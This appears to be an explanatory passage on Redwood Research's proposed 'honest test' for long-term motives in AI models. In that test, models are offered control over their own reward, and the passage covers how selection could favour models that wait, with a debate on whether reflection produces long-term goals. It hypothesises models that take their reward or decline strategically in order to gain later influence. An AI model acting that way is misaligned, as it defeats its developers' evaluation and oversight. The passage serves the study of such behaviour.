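Redwood Research suggests looking for long-term motives with what it calls an honest test. Developers offer a model real control over its own reward in an isolated system and tell it truthfully that misusing this control may stop them from releasing it. A model that cares only about present reward should give itself the maximum anyway. A model that wants influence later has a reason to decline, but so does a well-behaved model, so declining is weak evidence of long-term motives. A short-sighted model may also decline if it doesn't believe the offer. If developers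 keep discarding models that take the reward, they become an outer loop themselves and may select for models that can wait.

A model that finishes training with no weight on later steps might start to give them weight afterwards. Redwood Research expects that if a mostly short-sighted model has slight long-term goals, those goals may come to dominate as it reflects on what it wants, because a desire for present reward gives it little reason to preserve that desire. An agent with a discount factor of zero would not resist a change that took effect in the next step. Carlsmith is less convinced that reflection leads to long-term goals, and notes that many thoughtful people still care mainly about the near future.
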